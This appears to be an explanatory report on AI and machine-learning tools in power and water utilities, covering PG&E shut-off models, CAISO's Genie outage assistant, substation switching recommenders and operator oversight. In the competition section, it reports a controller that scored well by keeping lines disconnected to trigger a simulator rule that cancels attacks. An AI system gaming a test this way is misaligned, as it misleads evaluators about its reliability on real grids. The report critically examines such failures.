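Two state bodies oversee the programme. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) reviews each utility's wildfire plan, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires a report after every shut-off. PG&E submitted its plan for 2026 to 2028 in April 2025. In June, Energy Safety sent it back, citing 12 critical issues, including targets that left room for later changes and a poor explanation of how PG&E ranked its projects. Energy Safety approved a revised plan in February 2026.

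Approving a plan that also covers tree-cutting, inspections and new equipment does not test the shut-off models. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board came closer to doing so after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, when Energy Safety asked it whether utilities' risk models took sufficient account of extreme conditions. The board examined how the models estimate the consequences of a fire but not its likelihood, so its review left out PG&E's outage and ignition models. It made no recommendations on the models that utilities use for real-time decisions, reasoning that utilities could be expected to enter extreme forecasts faithfully. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not show that the models' output is correct.

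The board did find that the usual fire-spread equations have limits that matter for shut-offs. They come from laboratory fires in winds below 12 miles an hour, equivalent to about 30 miles an hour outdoors, and become less reliable in stronger wind. They also do not explicitly include burning embers, which can start new fires far ahead of the flames. PG&E uses Technosylva's simulations both as a separate criterion for shut-offs and in its comparison of harms, so the same error could affect both. The simulations are mostly conventional software, so excluding machine learning would not fix the problem.

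The CPUC also hired Technosylva to simulate fires that a PG&E shut-off in October 2019 might have prevented. Technosylva cautioned that the simulations showed only part of what might have happened and that a complete account would need more analysis. A different company's simulation would be a better check on PG&E's shut-off decisions today, since Technosylva now supplies part of the method PG&E uses to make them.

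### The judgement that the models replaced

Without these models, PG&E's managers would have to rely on forecasts, federal warnings, simple limits on wind and humidity, and their own experience. The models use records of 650,000 outages, more than any meteorologist could remember, and local details that no meteorologist could know, such as which of two valleys with the same wind has older poles and taller trees. PG&E can therefore treat the two valleys differently, whereas a simple wind limit would require it to cut off both or neither. When crews remove trees, later estimates can reflect the work.

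A written formula is also easier to examine than a manager's judgement. PG&E can run it on a storm from 1998, change the threshold and count the customers who would have been affected. If the formula is too cautious, a regulator can identify the number to change. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision made under pressure, and two managers might have decided differently on the same evidence.

Ocean winds seldom justify a shut-off, so a meteorologist relying on experience might have dismissed the danger in July. The forecasts and criteria supported a shut-off. But the event is weak evidence that they were right, since crews found no damage, and federal forecasters recognised the unusual risk at about the same time.

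The case for the models is therefore good but incomplete. It still needs a direct comparison, on the same past storms, between the current method and a simpler rule, such as the wind, humidity and moisture limits combined with a federal warning. If the simpler rule caught as many fires with only slightly more outages, its transparency might justify those extra outages. If it cut power to several times as many people, including many who need medical equipment, excluding the learned models would itself be dangerous.

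The same rule could serve as a fallback if the models failed. PG&E already checks most of the necessary conditions, and its staff hold a tabletop exercise and a fuller simulation each year before July. To use the fallback, they would need to practise at least one shut-off without the learned scores and know in advance how many more customers they would have to warn.

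## A language-model assistant for outage requests in California

Owners of power lines and power plants in California take them out of service for maintenance every day. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80 per cent of the state and part of Nevada, has to check each of these outages in advance. In July 2025 OATI, a company that already supplied CAISO's outage management software, announced a pilot of a language-model assistant called Genie to help with these checks. A year later OATI described Genie as live. Neither organisation appears to have published how often it is right.

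### What an outage request is

The owner of a line, transformer or power plant submits an outage request to take it out of service. The request identifies the equipment, gives start and end times, and may include notes in ordinary prose, such as a warning that the crew would need 12 hours to return a line to service.

CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it monitors many neighbouring grids and can order their operators to act. In that role it receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an OATI executive's account of a 2026 conference panel.

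In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare checking outage requests to airport security, because one bad entry can be costly. Engineers compare each request with other internal records, run simulations and watch the effects on the electricity market. To test a line outage, for example, they can remove the line from the network model and repeat the contingency analysis to see whether the grid could still survive another failure.

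A mistake in an outage request, such as a wrong date, could affect real-time operation. Suppose three identical lines carry 1,800 MW into a city, 600 MW each, and each can carry up to 1,000 MW. A crew plans to take one out on Wednesday, but somebody enters Thursday in the request. The study for Wednesday therefore includes all three lines. If one failed, the other two would carry 900 MW each, so the study finds no problem. On Wednesday the crew disconnects its line, and the remaining two carry 900 MW each. If either then failed, the last line would have to carry all 1,800 MW.

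Control-room staff would probably notice the error within minutes, because the energy management system would show no current on the disconnected line. But they would then have to reduce the flow to 1,000 MW and get 800 MW from fast-starting plants on the city's side, or ask the crew to return the line to service. With the right date, they could have arranged those plants the day before or moved the maintenance.

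CAISO has other chances to catch such a mistake. Its *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) describes a new rule that requires the transmission operator to get spoken approval from the coordinator's control room within the 30 minutes before work starts on the most critical planned outages. The coordinator can also pause scheduled outages when the grid becomes insecure.

Errors in a network model can also lead to limits on real equipment. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the coordinator limited the output of SunZia, a large wind and transmission project, to 1,064 MW because of concerns about how its contingency analysis modelled one of the project's automatic protection schemes. A bad outage request can put the same kind of error into the model, although the SunZia problem did not come from one.

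### How OATI built the assistant

OATI started with several months of meetings with more than 200 CAISO staff, its vice president Abhimanyu Thakur told the energy news site Latitude Media in July 2025. It then adapted language models to CAISO's past outage records, operating procedures and dictionary of operational terms. Instead of one general assistant, OATI built several agents, each a program that handles one part of the work:

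- A keyword agent scans a request and its notes for terms in CAISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies.
- Similarity agents look for earlier outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures.
- Report agents combine the results into a nightly summary for the transmission, generation and reliability departments.

Staff can also type questions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say Genie answers them using retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the records and procedures for relevant passages, then gives them to the language model, which writes an answer that references them. Latitude Media's account, based mostly on information from OATI, describes training the models on CAISO's data. Genie may do both, but the difference matters when CAISO revises a procedure. A search can find the new version as soon as someone adds it to the library, while a model trained on the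 old version has to be retrained.

OATI's engineers wrote synthetic, or invented, cases to test the agents, so the right answers are known. For example, a tester can put a wrong date into an otherwise normal request and see whether Genie flags it. But real requests may contain stranger mistakes that nobody thought to include.

In July 2025 CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time. Thakur said OATI did not want to build one giant system and only then check its accuracy. Testing the agents separately makes faults easier to locate, but agents that each do well alone may still produce poor results together. If a report depended on four agents that were each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all four would be right only about 81 per cent of the time. OATI planned to test the agents in parallel next and then add them to the outage software in stages.

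Genie runs in OATI's own data centres, where CAISO's outage data was already stored. OATI says these centres voluntarily follow NERC's CIP security standards. Keeping the data there reduces the risk of a leak but does not affect how accurately Genie interprets requests.

### What happened after December 2025

OATI aimed to make the pilot available inside CAISO's outage software by December 2025. CAISO said only that users would be able to test the tool by the end of the year, and that any AI capability would need testing, review and executive approval. At the end of December, CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot and gave no results (Mainzer, 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). In February 2026, OATI sponsored a DISTRIBUTECH conference session whose programme listed "deployment in an operation environment" as a topic (*Here, at last*, 2026).

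Khuhro gives the clearest statement that Genie went live, writing that it is in production and that reviewers use it through a chatbot, nightly reports and a map. OATI has an interest in saying so, but a CAISO adviser, Gopinathan, presented the work on the same panel, so OATI probably did not invent the deployment. It is unclear when Genie went live or how many of CAISO's reviewers rely on it.

Khuhro attributes several figures to CAISO. Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and looking up a procedure takes seconds instead of minutes. Reviewing outages takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. The eight minutes is only computing time, and people still review the requests afterwards, so these figures don't show that Genie has cut 40 hours of work to eight minutes. Measuring the saving would require comparing analysts' hours before and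 after Genie, including the time they spend checking what it flagged. In July 2025 CAISO was still working out the hours before Genie.

Faster reading alone may save only a modest amount of time. OATI's *MIT Tech Review*, a company post about that magazine's coverage, quotes Thakur as arguing that even a scan of less than a minute adds up over 200 or 300 outages. At a full minute each, 300 outages would take five hours, an eighth of the 40 hours. Most of the time therefore seems to go to work other than reading, though the two figures are a year apart and may cover different work.

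Accuracy matters more than speed here, and measuring it requires at least the share of faulty requests that Genie catches and the share of sound ones it wrongly flags. In a hypothetical batch of 500 requests, 10 contain a serious error. Genie finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 490, or about 25. Analysts then have about 34 flagged requests to investigate, and one faulty request goes unflagged. When someone asked the panel how to test for missed events, the answer was to compare the output with older methods, validate each use separately and keep people as a second line of defence. This advice is sensible, but people won't catch the errors Genie misses if they come to read only the flagged requests.

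Genie's uses have also expanded. In 2025 Thakur told Latitude Media that "we're not really doing predictions here". By mid-2026, according to Khuhro, one agent continuously monitored critical outages, and a new display showed each area's capacity margin, the generation it would have left after meeting demand. CAISO was also exploring learned models to forecast those margins, though it had not yet drawn any conclusions. CAISO's slides from May 2026 mention "testing a new AI tool" that monitors next-day capacity. This is probably the same project, though the slides don't name Genie. A wrong capacity margin could affect how many plants an area has ready the next day, so this use needs its own tests.

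### How language models get paperwork wrong

A conventional program can already consistently reject a request whose end date comes before its start date or whose equipment number doesn't exist, so a language model adds little to these checks. It is more useful for reading the notes, where one engineer may write "line can't come back before Friday" and another "12 hr recall".

The assistant must know the industry's abbreviations to understand the notes. Khuhro gives the example "Which outages impact COI?" In California, COI means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission path, but a general chatbot may take it for a certificate of insurance. An analyst would spot that mistake immediately. Confusing circuit 1 with circuit 2 between the same two substations is more dangerous, because the answer would look normal.

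Language models also make things up. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the panel that they invent categories of data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by writing a database query in the wrong language. An invented category usually causes an error message, but an invented sentence in a summary doesn't. Retrieval and references help because the analyst can open the procedure and check. References can still mislead if the passage comes from an old version of the procedure or doesn't support the answer.

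Omissions are harder to notice. If a nightly summary leaves out the note about the 12-hour recall, every remaining sentence and reference can still be correct. The analyst would have to read the original request to find the omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Similarity searches can also hide mistakes. If staff approved a request with a mistake last spring, a new request with the same mistake will resemble the approved one and so seem acceptable.

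### Checking advice with a simulation

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has proposed a stronger check. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid built from a network model and live measurements. The language model interprets an operator's question or a set of alarms and proposes a response. The digital twin then calculates how the response would affect the grid. The operator sees the recommendation with the simulated results and makes the final decision.

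eGridGPT is a research project, and its developers still had work to do on connecting the parts. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a later presentation from the laboratory, lists full automation of the link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step. The uses it describes include outage studies, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. The U.S. Department of Energy has since funded other AI tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

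A simulation is a good check because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the advice sounds. If the language model recommends a switching action that would overload a line, the simulation will show the overload. But it can only test the action it is given, using its own representation of the network.

| Error in the advice | Would the simulation reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The action would overload a line | Yes, if the network model is right | It calculates the flows and compares them with the limits |
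| The advice names a transformer that doesn't exist | Usually | The network model contains no such transformer |
| The outage record has the wrong date | No, if the simulation uses the same record | The network is wrong from the start |
| The operator asked about Wednesday and the model set up Tuesday | No | The result is correct for the wrong day |
| The summary omits the 12-hour recall | No | The flows on the lines don't depend on the note |
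| The action would energise a line while a crew is working on it | Not from the flows alone | An extra line often reduces the load on the others |

In the three-line example, a simulation for Wednesday would again include all three and show a safe 900 MW on each remaining line after a failure. Running a thousand scenarios would not help, because every one would contain the same error. The same limit applies to Khuhro's suggestion that agents can validate their own recommendations by rerunning contingency analysis.

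The digital twin can find some bad records by comparing them with measurements. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) lists detecting mismatches between the modelled network and actual operation among the twin's uses. If the model shows a line in service but the meters at both ends read zero, something is wrong. This check works only once the line is out. Records of future outages have to be checked against another source, such as the crew's own work schedule or a phone call to the line's owner. CAISO's rule on spoken approval is useful for this reason, although the approval comes late and the rule covers only critical outages.

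### Why an existing supplier made it easy

CAISO already used OATI's outage software and kept its outage data in OATI's data centres. Staff could therefore use Genie in a program they knew, and CAISO did not have to send sensitive records to a new company. Latitude Media called CAISO's long relationship with OATI key to the rollout. A new supplier would have had to get access to the data, learn CAISO's terminology and connect its product to a competitor's software.

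This convenience is a real benefit, since a tool that analysts must open separately and fill with copied data would create new chances for error. It doesn't show that Genie is better than the alternatives. OATI also built the agents, wrote the synthetic cases, hosts the models and published most of what the public knows about the results, so CAISO needs some evidence of its own. (Later cases show how suppliers add learned models with much less notice to the customer.)

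Adoption through an existing supplier can also be hard to see from outside. CAISO's *ISO Active Projects Through May 2026* (2026) lists 46 projects, and none has Genie in its name. The only one labelled AI is a $78,000 "Data fabric AI pilot", which may be unrelated. CAISO may have paid for Genie in some other way, and the pilot is not a secret. But a regulator who looked for AI only in the names of new projects could miss Genie.

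CAISO knew it was adopting AI and tested Genie in stages, so this is not fully a case of unvetted dependence. If Genie fails, staff can go back to reviewing requests by hand, provided CAISO still has enough analysts for about 40 hours of work per outage day, and more during the spring and autumn maintenance seasons.

CAISO also has the records for a better test than synthetic cases. It could run Genie on a year of old requests, including those in which staff later found mistakes, using only the information available at the time. It could then count the errors Genie caught, the errors it missed and its false alarms, and run the conventional checks on the same requests to see how many of the errors required a language model to catch.

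## Software that recommends switching actions to grid operators

When a line goes out of service, its power moves onto other lines and may overload one of them. The usual remedy is redispatch, in which the system operator pays a power plant on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and another on the far side to produce more. This is expensive; congestion management in Germany cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Operators can sometimes get the same relief for almost nothing by changing how lines connect inside a substation, but there are far too many possible changes for a person to examine. Some system operators now use software that searches these options and recommends a few.

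### Rerouting power inside a substation

Lines, generators and customers connect to a substation through a heavy conductor called a busbar. Many substations have two busbars, joined by a switch called a coupler. When the coupler is closed, the two busbars act as one junction, and power divides among the outgoing lines according to their electrical properties. Opening it splits the substation into two junctions, and the operator can choose what connects to each.

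Suppose two wind farms, producing 550 and 450 MW, feed a substation from which lines A and B run to the same city. Line A can carry 600 MW and line B 500 MW. With the coupler closed, 70 per cent of the power takes line A, which is overloaded at 700 MW, while line B carries only 300 MW. The operator could open the coupler, with the larger wind farm and line A on one busbar and the smaller farm and line B on the other. The lines would then carry 550 and 450 MW, both within their limits. But if line A failed, the larger wind farm could not deliver its power.

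Each of the four elements can go on either busbar, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. Exchanging the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only eight are distinct. Of these, only the one above keeps both wind farms connected and both lines within their limits. A person can check eight arrangements, but a substation with *d* elements has 2ᵈ⁻¹, or 512 for ten elements, and the total for several substations is the product of their individual counts.

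In a region with nine substations, each connecting six lines, a substation has 25 possible splits if every busbar must keep at least two lines. There are 32 arrangements, but one has no split and six leave a line by itself. The table shows how the count grows as operators open more couplers.

| Couplers open | Ways to choose the substations | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 × 25 = 225 |
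| 2 | 36 | 36 × 25² = 22,500 |
| 3 | 84 | 84 × 25³ = 1,312,500 |

There are about 1.3 million possible arrangements with up to three couplers open, and 5.4 trillion with no limit on the number open. Testing the 1.3 million for each hour of a day, against 100 possible equipment failures, would require 3.2 billion power-flow calculations, which would take a century at one per second.

### How a recommender chooses

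The software can first find candidate switching actions by searching as many grid arrangements as possible with a fast approximate calculation. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) instead proposes preparing a short list in advance, because searching every combination in real time is impractical.

A third source of candidate actions is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error on a simulated grid. The agent receives a reward for good results, such as keeping lines within their limits, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that earn high rewards more likely. A trained agent can propose an action almost instantly. However, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that agents often learn to do nothing, because the normal arrangement is usually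 satisfactory and better ones are rare.

The software then simulates each candidate. For speed, it can use factors calculated in advance from the layout of the network. If line *e* goes out of service, the new flow on another line is approximately

new flow = old flow + *L* × (flow that *e* carried)

where *L* is the share of *e*'s power that moves onto the other line. If *e* carried 300 MW and *L* is 0.4, a line that carried 500 MW will carry 620. This shortcut ignores losses and changes in voltage, so the software repeats the calculation for the best candidates with the full equations for alternating current (AC).

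Ranking requires a score. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, base theirs on each line's loading *ρ*, its current divided by its limit. Without the terms for cost and for how long an overload has lasted, it is

score = 200 × (sum of (*ρ* − 1)² over overloaded lines) − (sum of (1 − *ρ*)² over the other lines)

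Actions with lower scores rank higher. An action that leaves three lines at 70, 80 and 105 per cent of their limits scores 0.37. One that leaves them at 95, 96 and 97 per cent scores −0.005, so it ranks higher even though it leaves less spare capacity overall. The weight of 200 on overloads reflects the developers' judgement of how much worse an overload is than a thin margin.

In a control room, the last step is a person's approval. The competitions that produced much of the research leave this step out.

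### The competitions

RTE, the French grid operator, and its partners started a series of competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network* (L2RPN), in which contestants wrote software to prevent blackouts on a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, which used a small test network with 14 junctions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a later one, which used a standard network with 118 junctions and let the software change connections at little cost or change power plants' output at a higher cost. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) cautioned that contestants had partly tuned their methods to the set-up of each competition.

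The caution still applies to the 2026 edition, part of the EU-funded research project AI4REALNET. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered completed 189 of 208 final scenarios, each a simulated week on a 118-junction network. It chooses actions by optimisation and by simulating each candidate ten minutes ahead, with no learned decision rule. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. In the developers' own tests, it completed 706 of 764 scenarios, while a controller that did nothing completed 152.

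The team also tested three learned components. One proposed extra candidates, but any improvement was too small to detect. Another ranked candidates and at best matched the hand-written score. The third chose actions directly and did worse after training than before. Learned models other than the ones tested might do better.

Part of the controller's success came from a rule of the competition. The simulator "attacks" the grid by disconnecting lines without warning, but it cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already disconnected. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid had enough spare capacity. When the developers stopped it from opening these lines, the number of attacks across the 764 scenarios rose from 62 to 2,378, and the controller completed 679 scenarios instead of 706. On a real grid, disconnecting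 a line would not prevent a storm from damaging others in the region, and it would leave the grid with less backup. The developers acknowledge this in their paper. The controller did well in the competition by completing 91 per cent of the final scenarios, but that figure is therefore a poor estimate of how reliable it would be on a real grid.

### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a recommender called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where solar farms were adding to congestion. This version allowed at most three open couplers and required at least two lines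 or transformers on each busbar.

The full method plans a whole day at a time:

1. Fast approximate calculations test every permitted arrangement for every period of the next day, including what would happen if a piece of equipment failed.
2. A filter keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches, so that operators don't have to switch often.
3. An optimiser builds schedules from them. It assigns a cost to heavy line loading and to each switching action, finds the cheapest sequence, and repeats this with different costs.
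4. The software groups similar schedules and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways.
5. The commercial simulator that TenneT already used in operations repeats the calculations for these schedules with the full AC equations.

The tool shows operators its results in a table, which includes the default option of keeping every coupler closed. Operators prefer this option when it is safe. Simple schedules with few switching actions could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. The developers left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article, so this range does not measure the money the tool saves or how often operators follow its advice.

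The first version TenneT deployed tested a fixed list of schedules against each day's forecast, rather than running the full method every night. The full method's search took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of schedules every day. Developers updated the list about once a month, after going through the new schedules with the operators. Using a fixed list gives up some possible savings, but it lets operators study a schedule before they have to rely on it.

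GridOptions uses conventional optimisation, although its developers call it AI. They mention machine learning as one way to speed it up later. Artelys, a French software company that helped develop GridOptions, also built a reinforcement-learning agent for the 2023 L2RPN competition. In its January 2026 presentation *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition*, the company named data as the main obstacle to moving from the competition to the control room. Developers need data to train and test a model, and the model needs reliable data when it runs.

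Faster conventional software may also reduce the need for machine learning, because the more switching arrangements a program can check, the less it needs a learned model to guess which ones are worth checking. In April 2026, TenneT deployed a new platform that made its standard grid security checks at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

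Other operators are at a similar stage. Britain's NESO looked at such tools in the *Network Topology Optimisation* project and found them partly developed and operational at 13 system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. These operators still used them only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and NESO found only a handful of operators in the early stages of adopting machine learning. Machine-learning tools that recommend switching actions are therefore much more common in research than in control rooms.

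With GridOptions, a person makes every switching decision, but operators let software act by itself in other tasks. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has an AI tool that chooses and activates balancing energy, the extra power that corrects mismatches between supply and demand, without human approval.

### What an operator may miss

A tool is not necessarily safe just because a person must approve its advice. NERC's white paper warned that operators could lose track of the state of the system, trust one source of information over others that contradict it, or have more to check in less time.

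An operator who works out a switching schedule by hand has to learn which lines are heavily loaded and why. One who receives a finished schedule can skip that work, and may then understand less about the grid when an unexpected failure makes the schedule useless. An operator who has found the recommender's table right for months might also assume that a live measurement is faulty if it shows a line at 101 per cent of its limit while the table shows 92.

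How thoroughly operators can check advice depends on when it arrives. GridOptions works on the evening before, when an hour's wait is acceptable. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, found from two sessions in TenneT's control room that forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, while operators have less time to decide. In their design for a future tool, an operator facing a sudden outage would ask for new options within five minutes. The choice of twenty schedules that helps in the evening could be a burden in such an emergency.

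### Experiments with operators

Direct evidence from grid operators is scarce. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues tested ACAT, an early neural-network recommender, in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Their one participant worked through seven simulated emergencies with and without ACAT.

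The participant took longer with ACAT than on the first attempt without it in four of the seven scenarios. Memory affected the times, because the participant saw each scenario at least twice and in one case entered a remembered solution. In five scenarios the participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every measure. This distrust was reasonable because ACAT identified equipment by number instead of by the substation names that operators know, and it too often recommended cutting off customers, which the participant never needed to do. In one scenario ACAT helped the participant reach a better solution, but trust in it remained low.

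One person's results can't show how operators in general behave, but they can reveal faults in a tool. They also show that people may trust a recommender too little. An operator who ignores good advice loses its benefit and still spends time reading it.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). The operators completed the assigned tasks with little help, scoring 90 out of 100, and their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69. Only three of the eight rated usability and workload, and the researchers had chosen two of those three because they had done especially well in the earlier tasks. The three gave the tool 92 for usability and reported almost no workload.

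The test included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, as the paper acknowledges, so it shows that operators can use the tool but not whether they would catch a mistake.

Larger studies come from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. In a control room, checking a switching plan takes far more effort than accepting it. But the participants were not expert grid operators, and they had much less reason to be careful than operators do.

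That difference may matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the other nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic tasks. Grid operators may therefore be harder to mislead than the large experiment suggests.

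Expertise does not remove the effect entirely. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested software to help airline pilots choose where to divert a flight. Many pilots found red warnings hard to ignore even when they judged that the problem was not critical. Three pilots in one group ignored the software's recommendations, and two of them had considered how busy the airports were. This suggests that people resist bad advice best when they know something relevant that the display leaves out.

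A stronger grid experiment would compare groups of operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used this design in a simulated chemical plant, dividing 92 participants, mostly students, into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support. For a switching recommender, one group could work without the tool, another with good advice, and a third, needed to measure over-reliance, with advice that was occasionally wrong.

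### What a physics check and a right to refuse leave uncovered

Developers reasonably reply that an independent simulation, like the digital twin in eGridGPT, can screen out a learned model's bad proposals before they harm the grid, and that the operator can refuse any that get through. The model's errors would then mostly cost money, because the operator has to pay for redispatch when the model misses a cheap solution.

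The 2026 competition offers some support for the idea that an optimiser that performs poorly on its own can still suggest useful actions if something else tests them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used a mix of methods similar to the winning one. One of its conventional optimisers completed only 70 of 764 scenarios on its own, fewer than doing nothing. Their controller simulated proposals before using them, and removing that optimiser from it cut the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631.

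However, a wrong forecast can make the simulation's results wrong, just as a wrong outage record could in the California example. In the wind-farm example, suppose the operator opens the coupler because the farms are forecast to produce 550 and 450 MW, but they actually produce 300 and 520 MW. Line B then carries 520 MW, above its limit of 500 MW, even though the simulation was correct for the forecast. With the coupler closed, the lines would have carried 574 and 246 MW, both within their limits. For this reason, Viebahn and colleagues suggest evaluating GridOptions' schedules afterwards against real-time data.

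A simulation also can't show that an action breaks a limit it doesn't calculate. The first version of GridOptions optimised for line loading, and its developers listed voltage, the phase difference across an open switch, and grid stability after a disturbance as possible additions. NESO found no tool that handled line loading, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale. Operators can study the missing limits with other software if they have time and know which ones are missing.

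People can also change a plan after the check. In one ACAT scenario, the participant found a solution on the study computer that removed every violation. But on the console representing the real grid, the participant left out one of the solution's actions, confident that the rest would be enough, and some violations remained. The software could prevent this by running the simulation again on the exact actions the operator is about to take.

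An operator's right to refuse a recommendation adds less protection than it seems to if the operator and the simulation catch the same errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software makes 100 bad recommendations. The simulation rejects 90 of them, and an operator working alone would have rejected 80. If the two checks were independent, the operator would catch eight of the ten that pass the simulation, and two would get through. But those ten look safe in the simulation, and the operator mostly sees the simulation's results. If the operator catches only two of them, eight get through. Operators therefore need information from outside the tool, such as live measurements or a call to a maintenance crew.

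An operator who rejects a recommendation also needs an alternative. The evening before, a TenneT operator can choose another schedule, keep the couplers closed or arrange redispatch. Five minutes before a line trips, there may be no time to work out another option, and doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice.

### Keeping the skill to refuse

Operators who stop working out solutions by hand may become worse at judging the ones the software recommends. There is very little evidence on how fast this happens in grid control rooms. *Human AI collaboration in safety critical operational decision making*, a student thesis from Denmark, identifies loss of skill as a risk for organisations, but it is based on interviews with three people, only two of whom worked in energy. The ACAT experiment took up parts of three days, which was too short to observe any loss of skill.

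TenneT's operators can still fall back on the schedules they knew before GridOptions, which were the developers' benchmark for the tool. That is reasonable while the same people are on shift, but a new operator who has only chosen from the tool's list may not learn to construct a schedule. Training would therefore have to include evenings without the tool. TenneT could measure the tool's effect on this skill by having operators solve the same kind of congestion problem without it every year.

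Operators can also practise catching bad advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular tests of whether staff depend too much on an AI system. In a training simulator, an instructor could insert a schedule based on yesterday's forecast and see which operators notice the error.

Drill results are hard to interpret because control-room teams are small. If each of TenneT's eight operators faced one bad recommendation and all eight rejected it, the true rate at which operators accept bad recommendations could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 5 per cent would take 59 rejections in a row. The grid companies that already use these tools could reach that number by running the same drill and pooling their results.

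## Pumps, leaks, sewers and treatment in water utilities

TenneT's operators approve every switching action, and a manager at PG&E approves every shut-off. Some water utilities give models more control. K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, lets machine-learning models set chemical doses at its treatment plants without an operator approving each change. Other uses in water affect operations less directly. When a model detects a possible leak, the utility only sends out a crew, and when a model schedules pumps, a full tank usually gives staff hours to notice a mistake.

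### Finding leaks

Water companies divide their networks into districts and meter the flow into each one. At 3 a.m. most customers are asleep, so leaks make up much of the flow. A machine learning model predicts the normal night flow from the season, the day of the week and recent readings, and the software flags a district whose flow stays above the prediction. If the model predicts 10 cubic metres an hour and the meter shows 14, the excess is 4 cubic metres an hour, or 96 a day if it continues at that rate. Other models are trained on labelled recordings from sensors on the pipes to distinguish the hiss of a leak from the noise of pumps and traffic.

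All of this is advisory, because a crew still has to find the leak and dig. A false alarm wastes a visit, and a missed leak runs until it surfaces or someone surveys the street. If a pipe leaked throughout the year of training data, the model treats that leak as normal flow.

Leak detection is a common use of AI in water utilities, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. In June 2026 Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, published a plan for AI in the industry. Kurrant's *Ofwat Backs AI For The Water Sector* reports that the companies' own data and AI managers told Ofwat that every company had some AI in live use, and that leakage and network operations were among the most common applications. Kurrant gives no figures for leaks found or water saved.

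United Utilities, which supplies north-west England, chose a platform called HARVI in 2018 partly to detect burst pipes, but the trial result it announced was for energy. A good measure for leaks would be how much sooner crews find them. Finding a leak of 4 cubic metres an hour ten days earlier saves 960 cubic metres of water. Total leakage is a poorer measure because it also falls after a mild winter or when a company replaces old mains.

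### Predicting blockages and controlling overflows

Grease, wet wipes and tree roots gradually narrow sewers. A model can learn how high the water usually stands at each sensor for a given hour and amount of rain. A high level that would be normal during a storm suggests a blockage downstream if it occurs on a dry afternoon. This use of machine learning is also advisory. According to Kurrant, companies in England and Wales combine sewer readings, rainfall forecasts and records of past blockages to predict spills and decide which pipes to clean before heavy rain.

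Once a crew has cleaned a pipe, nobody can tell whether it would have blocked, much as PG&E cannot tell whether a shut-off prevented a fire. But crews can record the deposits they find. A company could clean 100 pipes that the model flagged and 100 chosen at random. If 40 of the flagged pipes and 10 of the random ones contained heavy deposits, the model would be much better than chance at locating them. Kurrant's summary of the Ofwat plan includes no result of this kind.

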